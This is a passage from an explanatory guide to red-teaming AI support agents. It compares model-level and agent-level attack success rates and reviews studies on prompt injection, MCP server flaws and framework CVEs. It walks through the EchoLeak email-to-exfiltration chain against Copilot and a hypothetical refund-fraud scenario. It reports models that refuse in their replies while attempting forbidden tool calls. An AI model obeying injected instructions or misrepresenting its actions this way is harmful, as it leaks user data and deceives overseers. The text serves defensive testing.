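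Results also depend on the harness, the code that runs the agent and feeds it the test cases. *Heads of Security* limited each run to 12,288 tokens (pieces of words) and dropped two office tasks for one model and five for another. An agent that reaches such a limit before the attacker's last step counts as having resisted. Debenedetti and colleagues' best-informed single attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 57.7% with the same type of attack on the enlarged set. The percentages alone don't show whether the cases, the version of GPT-4o or the harness caused the difference. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks testers to report the versions of the model and harness, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary with every result.

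A more basic limit of simulated tools is that they may not show how the real service would respond. An AgentDojo tool is a short Python function that receives the simulated data directly, so it doesn't have a real service's login, account permissions or bugs. A simulated test can show that an agent asked for another customer's order, but whether the shop's order service would have handed it over depends on a check in that service's own code. The simulated tool includes that check only if its author thought to write it.

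## Whether results from the model carry over to the agent

Replaying a saved context is much cheaper than running the whole support assistant. If replay results predicted how the full assistant behaves, a tester could do most of the work on the model and run the agent only to confirm the results. Several studies since 2024 conclude that model results don't predict agent results, although some of these conclusions go further than the experiments can support.

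### Chat refusals and browser agents

Much of the early evidence comes from a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o harmful tasks both in chat and as a browser agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o complied with 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent when the requests were made directly. The agent's figure rose to 100% when the researchers combined several attacks, but this gives the attacker more tries, so 74% is the fairer comparison. In another study in the survey, by Chiang and colleagues, a model refused every malicious task on its own but failed to refuse 46.6% of them when it ran as a web agent.

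GPT-4o is obsolete, so its exact figures are out of date. The study is still a reason to ask whether a model's refusals apply to its actions as well as its text.

### One model attacked at both levels

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model set to low reasoning, both on its own and in the middle of an agent's work. The test system was a sales analyst for Shopify stores with six agents: one that talks to the user, one that manages the report, and four specialists. The team gave it four ordinary requests and recorded the run with AgentSeer, their tool for turning an agent's log into a graph. The graph links each of the run's 29 model calls, which it labels *actions*, to the agents, tools and memory involved.

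The attack objectives came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. From 50 random objectives, the team kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, revised them after each failure and judged the replies. Only its top score of 10 counted as a success. The experiment had three main parts:

1. *The model alone.* With four rounds per objective, the attacks succeeded on 15 of the 38 objectives (39.5%).
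2. *Replay in the agent.* The team added the 15 successful prompts to the saved contexts of the 29 actions. The prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages, 42% as messages from the AI and 40% as tool messages.
3. *New attacks in the agent.* The team took 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed against the model alone and attacked them again at each action, with five rounds instead of four. The attacking model could now see the action's context. The average success rate was 46% at tool-calling actions and 37% at the others.

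Wicaksono and colleagues describe tool-calling actions as 24% more vulnerable. This is a relative figure ($46/37 \approx 1.24$), and the absolute difference is 9 percentage points. They also conclude that some weaknesses are "agentic-only", meaning an attacker can exploit them in the agent but not in the model alone.

HarmBench objectives ask for harmful content, so a success here means that the model wrote something it should have refused, not that it leaked customer data or moved money. The team also attacked one saved model call at a time, much as the b3 benchmark does, so the experiment tested a model in an agent's context rather than a working agent.

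### What to compare the 57% with

The 39.5% is a share of all 38 objectives, while the 57% comes from 15 prompts that the team had selected because they worked, so the two figures don't show that the agent is easier to attack. Wicaksono and colleagues interpret the 57% as a loss of effect, since all 15 prompts had succeeded against the model.

That comparison isn't sound either, because a prompt that worked once may not work again. If many prompts each work some of the time, the ones that happen to succeed in a single test will look more reliable than they are. The right baseline is how often the same 15 prompts succeed when replayed against the standalone model, but the paper describes no such replays.

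The new attacks show how much this baseline could matter. When the team reused successful agent prompts in identical contexts, the prompts lost 50–80% of their effect. At one action, the original attacks succeeded on 67% of the objectives, but a single replay succeeded on only 20%. The published figures don't establish whether the 15 model-level prompts were equally unstable. If they were, they would succeed in only 20–50% of replays against the model, and 57% would mean they worked better in the agent. If they were stable, 57% would be a real loss.

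The differences between actions are better evidence that context matters. Success rates for the replayed prompts ranged from 13% at one action to 87% at another. With only 15 prompts, some of this spread must be due to chance, but probably not all of it.

### Chance and extra attempts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal numbers of tries can distort comparisons of attack success rates. In one study it examines, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the older one on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, to each of a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks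 in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, though with a different judge.

Wicaksono and colleagues ran 4 rounds of attack per objective against the model alone and 145 in the agent (five at each of 29 actions). The table shows what would happen if the agent's context made no difference, under three assumptions about how hard the objectives are. All three roughly reproduce the 39.5% result for the model alone.

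| Chance of success per round | Model alone, 4 rounds | Failed objectives, 5 new rounds | Failed objectives, at least one success in 145 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% for every objective | 39% | 47% | Almost 100% |
| 20% for half, 5% for the other half | 39% | 38% | Over 99% |
| 50% for two-fifths, 1% for the rest | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the second row, an easier objective survives four rounds with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ and a harder one with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. About a third of the failed objectives are therefore of the easier kind, and five new rounds succeed on

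$$0.335\,(1-0.8^5) + 0.665\,(1-0.95^5) \approx 0.38$$

of them.

The last column shows that most objectives that failed in 4 rounds would succeed at least once in 145, even if the agent changed nothing. A few such successes are therefore not evidence of an agentic-only weakness. The averages of 46% and 37% are harder to interpret. Under the first two assumptions, chance and one extra round explain most or all of both. Under the third, they explain only 9%, which would mean the agent's context has a large effect. The calculation treats rounds as independent, although each attack built on earlier failures.

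Some real effect seems likely, given the spread between actions, but this experiment can't show how large it is.

The judge could also have contributed. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's replies. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. A tester who compares a model with an agent should therefore check the judge against human labels for both.

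### An experiment with the missing control

To measure the effect of the agent, the tester has to give the attacker the same number of tries at both levels and measure the resulting prompts on fresh runs. With the support assistant, it could work like this:

1. Choose about 20 objectives, such as a refund for the undamaged teapot.
2. Search for attacks on the model, using a short context with only the system prompt, the tool definitions and the ticket. Search separately in the full assistant, with the same attacking model, judge and number of rounds.
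3. Keep every prompt that worked, but don't count the run in which it worked. Replay each one 20 times on the model and 20 times in the assistant.
4. Repeat the replays on the model with harmless text added, so that the context is as long as the assistant's. This shows whether length alone makes a difference.

Invented results for the third step might look like this:

| | Success on the model | Success in the assistant |
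|---|---|---|
| Prompts found on the model | 50% | 20% |
| Prompts found in the assistant | 15% | 45% |

Here the attacks carry over poorly in both directions. The success rate of prompts found on the model drops from 50% there to 20% in the assistant, and that of prompts found in the assistant drops from 45% there to 15% on the model. If the first row were 50% and 48%, the assistant would have made almost no difference. A tester without the left-hand column, however, would see a drop from 100% to 48%. To call a weakness agentic-only, the tester would need prompts that keep working in the assistant and a search on the model that still fails after an equal number of tries.

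With ten prompts in each row, the two main columns take 800 runs, half of them in the full assistant. A researcher who claims that agents are weaker than their models needs these runs as evidence. The shop has little reason to do them, since it needs to know how its own assistant behaves and can test that directly.

### Requests with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by writing each harmful request in a chat version and two versions with tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. They tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests each and checked the tool calls against twenty fixed rules for violations such as a missing authorisation. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools.

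These figures also need to be compared with how often the model made an unsafe call when it had *not* refused in chat. The last column below shows this rate, calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
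| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |

A refusal in chat predicted safer behaviour with tools in all five models. It was associated with half the rate of unsafe calls for Llama and Gemma, but with little difference for Qwen. A failure to refuse in chat didn't always carry over to tool use either. Between 38% and 86% of the requests that the models didn't refuse in chat led to no unsafe call, often because the model called no tool. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

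Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to tools alone, because the requests with tools named specific tools and the chat requests didn't. They also classified each request based on a single chat run, so some refusals may have been due to chance.

They also looked inside the models for a cause. In four of the five, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it prevented 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model then called no tool. The weaker signal seems to explain some of the unsafe calls, but it leaves most of them unexplained.

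Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to Wicaksono and colleagues' similarly titled study), avoided the problem of comparing separate runs by checking the tool calls and final reply of the same run. They gave six frontier models tools and harmful requests. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave 266 replies that refused the request and exposed no personal data, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. These results show that a judge who sees only the reply can miss many attempted forbidden calls, though the study doesn't compare a model with an agent.

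Their results also show why a model that is safe in one setup may not be safe in another. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models. However, it called no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. A product that needs tools to do its job would lose most of the protection that comes from not calling them.

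### The same model in two frameworks

A framework is the ready-made code that runs the agent loop around a model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pairings of model and framework in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its 3,876 attack tasks include direct attacks and indirect ones, which enter through a tool, an environment or a skill (a set of instructions the agent can load). As in AgentDojo, code checks the state of the simulated service to decide whether an attack succeeded.

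The team first gave the agents the malicious goals as plain requests, and almost none of the requests succeeded. This is evidence against the GPT-4o browser study, since agents built on newer models refused such requests, though the tasks were different. The platform doesn't test the models without agents, so it can't show whether the same models would have refused in chat.

The team learned little from plain refusals about resistance to better attacks. In the platform's "workflow" domain (a subject area like travel or finance, unrelated to the agent-workflow level), optimised direct attacks succeeded 31–69% of the time, depending on the pairing, and indirect attacks succeeded 7–66% of the time. The 7% rate was for GPT-OSS-120B, which also completed only 57% of the ordinary tasks in that domain.

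GPT-5.2 is the only model that ran in two frameworks, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw, so only its results can be used to compare frameworks on the same model.

| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks, all domains | 58.8% | 38.6% |
| Indirect attacks, all domains | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Direct attacks, workflow | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Indirect attacks, workflow | 63.1% | 26.1% |
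| Indirect attacks, legal | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Indirect attacks, browser | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, all domains | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, workflow | 76.4% | 61.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a framework's design can greatly improve security with little loss of usefulness. The overall figures support this, but the workflow figures support it less, because OpenClaw's completion rate on ordinary tasks was also 15 points lower there. In the legal and browser domains, OpenClaw's advantage against indirect attacks almost disappears.

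Chen and colleagues also kept attacks that had worked on a surrogate agent, which creates a selection effect like the one in Wicaksono and colleagues' replays. The surrogate they name is GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and attacks may be weaker in OpenClaw simply because they were tuned to that SDK. A fair test would also optimise attacks against OpenClaw and run them in both frameworks.

With the same attacks, GPT-5.2 scored 69% in one framework and 31% in the other, so no fixed factor could convert a score from testing the model alone into both numbers.

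### What to reuse and what to rerun

If an attack succeeds against the model alone, the tester can use the result as evidence that the model can misbehave in that context. The tester should rerun the attack in the agent before quoting a success rate for the product, and shouldn't count a failed attack on the model as a pass for the agent.

| Result from the model | Use for the agent |
|---|---|
| An attack that keeps working on the shop's own saved context | Reuse as proof that the model can produce that output; rerun to see whether the text gets in and what happens next |
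| Attack texts from other tests | Reuse as starting points and adapt them to the product |
| A ranking of two model versions on identical contexts | Reuse to choose which version to test first; rerun before switching |
| A success rate | Rerun |
| A refusal, or no successes | Rerun, with attacks through every input |
| A refusal judged only from the reply | Rerun and check the tool calls |

A result also stops being valid when the shop changes the framework, system prompt or list of tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the share of GPT-5.2 runs with no forbidden tool call ranged from 16% to 73% depending on a few sentences in the system prompt.

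An attack that works on the model can fail in the agent because search never retrieves the text, a guardrail removes it, or the model loses track of the attacker's goal halfway through a long task. An attack that fails on the model can also work on the agent, because the agent gives an attacker more places to put the text and more steps at which to try. Its tools also allow harm that no single output reveals, like the eight $50 refunds. Chen and colleagues found that agents were weakest against this kind of harm, such as data theft through a series of normal-looking calls, and strongest when the content itself was openly forbidden. A model's refusal to write malware is therefore probably a better guide to whether the agent will write malware than to whether it will pay an improper refund.

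An attack that works only in the agent is worse for the shop than one that works only on the model, because it may go unnoticed until a thief finds it, while the other wastes an afternoon of the tester's time. He should therefore spend some of his agent runs on attacks that failed against the model. Suppose 12 of his 60 attack texts worked on the model. He can run those 12 in the agent, along with 20 chosen at random from the other 48. If any of the 20 succeeds, he should run the remaining 28 as well. Even if none does, as many as five of those 28 could plausibly still work.

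## Testing the application around the agent

If none of the 60 attack texts gets the support assistant to request an improper refund, the test doesn't show whether the payment service would reject one. The tester can find out by leaving out the model and testing the software around it, mostly with methods that predate language models.

In a *penetration test*, an authorised tester attacks the running software. *Code analysis* examines the source code without running it, for example by following a value from a web form to a database query, and compares the product's components with lists of known flaws. An *intercepting proxy* is a program that sits between two others and lets the tester read, change and resend each request. In an ordinary web application, the proxy goes between the browser and the server. An agent's tool calls start on the server and don't pass through that proxy, so the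 tester needs a second one between the agent loop and the tools.

### Conventional flaws in the support assistant

| Flaw | What it is | In the support assistant | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | The software hands over a record without checking that it belongs to the person asking | A customer looks up a stranger's order | Resend a lookup with the other test account's order number |
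| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An attacker gets a server to contact an address that he can't reach himself | If customers could submit links to photos, a link could point to the internal payment service | Submit a link to a test server and watch for a connection |
| Database injection | Input text becomes part of a database command | An "order number" makes the lookup return every order | Code analysis; malformed order numbers |
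| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's text runs as a script in someone else's browser | A reply runs a script in the staff console | Hand-written replies with a harmless script |
| Weak sandbox | Code in a closed-off environment can reach things outside it | If the assistant ran code to work out partial refunds, that code could read the payment key | Run test code that tries to open files and connections |
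| Exposed secret | A password or key lies where an outsider or the model can read it | The payment key appears in the system prompt or an error message | Search the code, contexts, traces and error messages |
| Leak between tenants | One customer's data reaches another through something they share | A stored search result from one session turns up in another | Use both accounts at once, with marked records |
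| Alterable logs | The agent or an attacker can delete or forge the record of events | A ticket with line breaks adds a fake "refund approved" entry | Compare the log with the payment records |

Ownership checks are easy to get wrong in an agent because the loop may use one shared account for every customer. If it logs in to the order service as "support-assistant", the service receives the same username for every ticket. To check ownership, the service also needs the customer's identity, which the loop has to take from their login session. If the model fills it in as part of the tool call, a hostile ticket can change it.

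A few conventional flaws take a form that a tester used to websites might not expect. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used the lengths of tokens sent over the network to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The attack did not exploit a fault in the model, and the only remedy was to transmit the model's output more securely.

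### Sending tool calls straight to the gateway

A *gateway* is software that receives tool calls and passes on or blocks each one. OWASP recommends sending crafted calls directly to the gateway, so that the result doesn't depend on the model. If the shop has no gateway, the tester sends the calls to each tool's back end.

For refunds, he could log in as the customer with the cracked kettle and send these:

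| Call | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $38 on order 1182, the kettle | Paid |
| The same call again | No second payment |
| $38 on the other test account's order | Refused |
| $400 on his own $400 order, with no approval | Held for staff |
| The same, with "approved by manager" typed into a field | Held, since no approval is on record |
| $50 on that order, eight times | Held for staff once the total passes $50 |
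| Minus $38 | Refused |
| A call to a tool that the assistant shouldn't have | Refused |
| Any of these without valid credentials | Refused |

The first call shows that the test setup works. Without it, a service that was switched off would get nearly perfect marks. After each call, the tester checks the refund table as well as the response, because a service can issue a refund and then return an error.

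Suppose the $400 call goes through. Even if the system prompt forbids such refunds, the payment service never reads it. To enforce the rule, the shop needs to route every refund request through code that compares the amount with the limit and checks for an approval record.

The developers may also point out that customers can't contact the gateway through the web form, but the model can put the same values into a tool call. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output.

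A better objection is that the loop may block the $400 request before it reaches the payment service. The shop then has one working control instead of the two it thought it had, which is less urgent than having none. The tester can check which is true by sending the same request both directly to the payment service and through the loop.

### Searching with different users' credentials

The search index needs a direct test of its own. Suppose that, besides public answers, the shop indexes each customer's past tickets and some staff notes, one of which states that refunds under $20 skip the fraud check. The tester can proceed as follows:

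1. Plant a staff note and a past ticket for each test account, each containing a different invented word.
2. Search for every word as the first customer, the second customer, a staff member and someone who hasn't logged in. Repeat with ordinary questions that should match the same documents.
3. Compare the results with what each person can open in the system that the documents came from.
4. Delete one document, restrict another, and search again. OWASP includes this step because the index or a cache may keep an old copy.

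If the first customer's search returns the staff note, the retriever has failed whatever the model does next, because the data has already left the trust boundary, as OWASP puts it. The loop sends the context, including the note, to an outside provider and may save it in traces that many employees can read. Even a model that usually withholds the note may reveal it if a customer keeps rewording his question. He could also learn the rule without seeing the note quoted, for example if the assistant answers "yes" when he asks whether a $15 refund would go through without a check.

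Some products search everything and then use ordinary code to remove forbidden results before they enter the model's context. This can work, so the tester should judge the results that remain after filtering. The tester should also find out who else can query the index, since the filter protects only the requests that pass through it.

OWASP suggests two further tests that involve no model. In the first, the tester forges a document's author or date and checks whether the system gives the document more weight. In the shop, for example, a customer might be able to post an answer under the name "Returns desk". In the second, a tester with read access to the search index tries to reconstruct the original text from its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the index uses to compare texts by meaning. If this works, a stolen backup of the index is as serious as a stolen copy of the documents.

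### Replacing the model with a script

Direct calls test one component at a time. To test all the software together, the tester replaces the model with a stub that emits the worst tool calls the loop will accept:

1. List every tool the loop offers, with the arguments it allows.
2. For each harm in the plan, write the sequence of outputs that would cause the most damage. The calls must have the correct format, or the loop will reject them for an uninteresting reason.
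3. Point the loop at a script that returns these outputs in order. The script ignores the ticket, apart from copying any reference number that a later call needs.
4. Run the honest kettle sequence first, to confirm that the stub works.
5. Log in as an ordinary customer, file a harmless ticket and run each hostile sequence. The login matters because the software should apply that customer's permissions.
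6. Record which calls the loop passed on, what each back end did, what changed in the databases, and whether the logs and alerts showed it.

Invented results for the support assistant might look like this:

| Stub's output | What the software did | Remaining damage |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $400 on the customer's own order | The loop held it for staff | None, unless staff approve it |
| Refund of $50 on that order at each of the 12 steps | The payment service paid all 12 | $600 |
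| Refund of $38 on a stranger's order | The payment service refused | None |
| Lookups of 11 strangers' orders, then a reply listing them | The order service returned all 11, and the reply went out | 11 customers' addresses |
| A reply containing a script | The console displayed it as text | None |

The second row is worse than the eight instalments in the original plan. A service that keeps no running total of refunds doesn't stop at the order price, so a customer who paid $400 gets back $600.

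Testers can also use the stub to test logging. OWASP asks them to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter logs. The stub can request a refund and then return malformed output that crashes the loop. If the loop writes its log only at the end of each run, that log will have no record of the refund. The payment service should keep its own log, which the agent's account can't edit.

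### A limit on the damage but not its likelihood

For one ticket, let $s$ be a possible sequence of model outputs, $p(s)$ the chance that a given attack produces it, and $L(s)$ the loss that the software then allows. The expected loss is at most the largest loss:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(s) \le \max_s L(s)$$

The stub test covers the right-hand side and gives no information about $p(s)$, because the tester chose the outputs. The $600 figure would be the same whether the model obeys one hostile ticket in ten or one in a million.

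The tester can call $600 a limit on refunds per ticket because he has confirmed two controls that hold whatever the model does: at most 12 steps per ticket and at most $50 per automatic refund. A few bad runs wouldn't establish that limit. If he tried ten sequences and the worst cost $400, he would know only that the loss can reach $400. Because the limit applies to each ticket, a customer who files 100 tickets could take $60,000. If the shop keeps a running total of refunds for each order and refuses any refund that would push the total above the purchase price, no customer can get back more than he paid, however many tickets he files.

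This is why the stub test is worth running early in an assessment. If the worst outcome is a $5 voucher, the shop doesn't need an exact attack success rate. If it is a leak of every customer's address, the shop should fix the order service before anyone spends two days measuring that rate.

### A video file that reached internal systems

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI red team found a typical application flaw, server-side request forgery, in a product that used generative AI to process videos. The product relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling audio and video. A specially made video file could cause the server to send requests to internal resources, which an attacker could use to gain higher privileges.

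The attack worked without manipulating a model. A component check could have found the old FFmpeg version, and a penetration test could have shown that it was exploitable. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation still helps if someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg. The support assistant would have the same risk if it accepted photos or videos of damaged goods.

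### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

Frameworks can bring such flaws into many products at once. Microsoft (2026) described two in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Both are in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

The first affected the Python version, and Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city name to a search tool, which inserted it into a line of Python code and ran that code. A hostile prompt could get the model to pass code instead of a city name. The developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but Microsoft's researchers bypassed the list. The corrected version accepts only a short list of safe operations. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives 1.39.4 as the first fixed version and advises anyone who can't upgrade to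 avoid the affected in-memory store in production.

The second flaw was a weak sandbox in the .NET version. A tool let the agent run code in an isolated cloud container, and a helper function copied files from the container to the computer running the agent. The developers had mistakenly marked this helper as a tool the model could call, and nothing restricted where it saved files. An attacker who controlled the model's output could create a program in the sandbox and copy it to the computer's startup folder, where it would run when a user next signed in. NIST, the US standards agency, classes this as path traversal, meaning that input can direct a program to files outside the intended folder. Version 1.71.0 removed the helper from the model's tools and added a check on the path. For users who couldn't upgrade at once, *CVE-2026-25592*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, suggests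 a filter that checks the path in each call against a list of permitted paths.

Conventional methods could have found both. Code analysis tools commonly flag functions that run text as code. Comparing the tools the model receives with the tools the developers meant to provide would have revealed the misplaced helper. This comparison takes a few minutes and should be part of every assessment.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) lists the second flaw under the Python package, although its title names the .NET version. Microsoft says a related upload function had a similar flaw in both versions, so a tester who gets a match from an automated component check has to read the advisory and check which functions the product uses.

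### A flaw in AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is a Microsoft prototype for designing and trying out agents. It can connect them to tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to a model through MCP.

Microsoft (2026) found that a web page could run any program on a developer's computer through AutoGen Studio's MCP connection. The attack combined three faults:

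- The connection accepted requests only from pages on the same computer. A browsing agent on that computer could open a hostile page whose script then got past the check.
- The login code skipped MCP addresses, because its authors expected the MCP code to do its own check. The MCP code had none, so switching on a login for the rest of the program didn't protect this part.
- The request itself named the program to start, and AutoGen Studio started it without checking whether it was an MCP server.

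The agent only had to open the page. A tester could have found the missing login and the unchecked command with one direct connection, without using a model. The missing login is easier to overlook because applications commonly trust requests from the same computer, which was reasonably safe until agents began to browse the web from there.

The developers now require a login for the connection and keep the start command on the server. Few people were exposed because the flawed code was never in a published package. It affected only those who had built AutoGen Studio from the development branch during a limited period.

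### Counting flaws in MCP servers

Single cases don't show how common such flaws are. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. He obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. To measure the scanner's errors, he checked 294 of its findings by hand, 42 for each of seven types of weakness.

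| Weakness | Servers flagged | Checked findings that were real | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access control | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Request forgery | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Forwarding a caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |

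The last column is the first percentage multiplied by the second. For command injection, the correction cuts 152 flagged servers to about 25. The scanner could detect a risky function but often couldn't determine whether outside input reached it. Overall, 11.1% of servers had at least one finding that Kraishan rates as high severity. He corrects that share to about 7.6%.

Kraishan also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained a real flaw. He calls this 1.7% miss rate small, but the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,000 files (95% interval roughly 1,200 to 14,000). It reported only 4,719 findings, many of them false, so it may have missed more real flaws than it found. The corrected percentages are therefore lower bounds, as Kraishan says, and the true ones may be much higher. He judged all the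 samples alone and didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) went further by running the server to confirm each flaw. The system first analyses the code to trace tool arguments to dangerous functions. It then gives an AI agent prompts meant to send hostile input along that path, and rewrites the prompts until the attack has a visible effect or the attempts run out. It found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 code repositories, and 67 of them had received CVE numbers.

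The team tested VIPER-MCP and two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 flawed servers, or 7.7%. The other two scanners raised false alarms on 25% and 43% of the clean servers and missed 73% and 64% of the flawed ones. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers. The team attributes the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't check for, so all 10 must be among the other 63 servers. Its miss rate on those is about 16%, still much lower than the other scanners' overall rates.

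Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that were live on the internet in July 2026 by sending tool calls directly, much as the shop's tester does at the gateway. Of 414 servers, 380 (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access, but that figure overstates the problem because some of these servers used keys or other tokens. In one round of measurements, 106 of 464 servers let anyone call their tools without credentials. Padilla checked the stronger findings by hand and found 68 vulnerabilities to report to the developers.

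Some of the evidence was indirect. To detect request forgery, Padilla looked for telltale data in the response or a call that took over five seconds longer than another. In one case, the server took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. This delay suggests the server tried to contact an internal address, but a firewall that silently drops the request could cause the same delay.

The studies' results differ most on *tool poisoning*, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla reports it for 47 of 414. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 1,899 servers that put it at 5.5%. The studies used different samples and definitions. Padilla's category includes tools whose definitions change during a session, whereas Kraishan searched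 for openly hostile wording and could have missed anything disguised. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for a server the shop might want to use.

If the shop does connect the assistant to an outside server, a clean test may not stay valid for long. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved to a different internet host under the same name. He thinks most of these moves were routine, but the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show when they change. The tester should save the host, package version and tool definitions with his results, and the shop should block changes until someone has reviewed them.

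### What tests without the model miss

A flaw in a tool's code doesn't show that an attacker can get a model to reach it. Padilla explicitly left out attacks in which a hostile document leads a model to misuse a legitimate tool. Sun and colleagues ran an agent, which often altered the hostile input before it reached the tool. In one case it kept replacing the attacker's value with an ordinary project number, and in another it neutralised the characters that made the attack work. The system needed five rounds of prompts to exploit the first flaw and eight to exploit the second. These alterations aren't reliable protection, since both attacks eventually succeeded, but they make the number of flaws in a server's code a poor estimate of how many a customer could exploit by filing tickets. Sun and colleagues used only one model, GPT-5.4, for the large scan, and another model might alter more or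 less of the hostile input.

The other gap is harm done entirely through permitted actions. VIPER-MCP doesn't count a tool as flawed if it is meant to run arbitrary commands, because that is its expected behaviour. This rule makes sense for a code scanner, but an agent with such a tool can do serious damage even when the code has no errors.

The support assistant has a milder version of this problem. When the hostile note in the kettle ticket leads to a $45 refund for the undamaged teapot, order 1190 belongs to the customer, the amount is below $50, and nobody has refunded the order before. Even a corrected payment service with a running total would pay. Similarly, making the console display every script as harmless text wouldn't help if the reply is a plain sentence telling a customer to phone a fraudster's number. A stub can produce both outputs, but the software will accept them just as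 it would accept a legitimate refund and a genuine phone number. To recognise the harm, the tester needs to know what the customer was owed and where the phone number came from, and the payment service and the console have no record of either.

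## Tracing a finding that spans several layers

The $45 refund for the undamaged teapot required a model that followed a hostile note, a loop that passed on the request, and a payment service whose rules allowed it. When a joint test ends in a loss like that, the tester must identify which parts made it possible. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good real example because its discoverers described each step and the control it bypassed.

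### From an incoming email to stolen data

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the assistant searches the emails, files and chats that she can open and adds what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from that context by sending her an email. The attack worked when she asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and she didn't have to click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

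The browser sent the data out in the web address of an image it tried to load automatically, as in OWASP's Markdown example. An ordinary link can leak the same data, but only if someone clicks on it.

| Link in the chain | Layer | Control that should have stopped it | Single-layer test that would have found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email passes as ordinary business mail | Workflow | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | Send the classifier hostile emails worded as requests to a human reader |
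| Copilot's search adds the email to a context that also holds internal data | Workflow | A rule separating outside mail from internal documents, which Copilot lacked | Plant an outside email, ask ordinary questions and inspect the context |
| The model picks out sensitive data and puts it in a web address | Model | The model's own resistance to instructions in retrieved text | Replay a saved context that contains the email, many times |
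| The address survives in the reply | Application | A filter that removes outside links | Give the filter hand-written replies with every form of link and image |
| The browser requests the image without a click | Application | A content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from | Check whether any site on the list will pass a request on to an outside server |
| A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetches the attacker's address | Application | Limits on what the Teams service will fetch | Ask the service directly to fetch an address on a test server |

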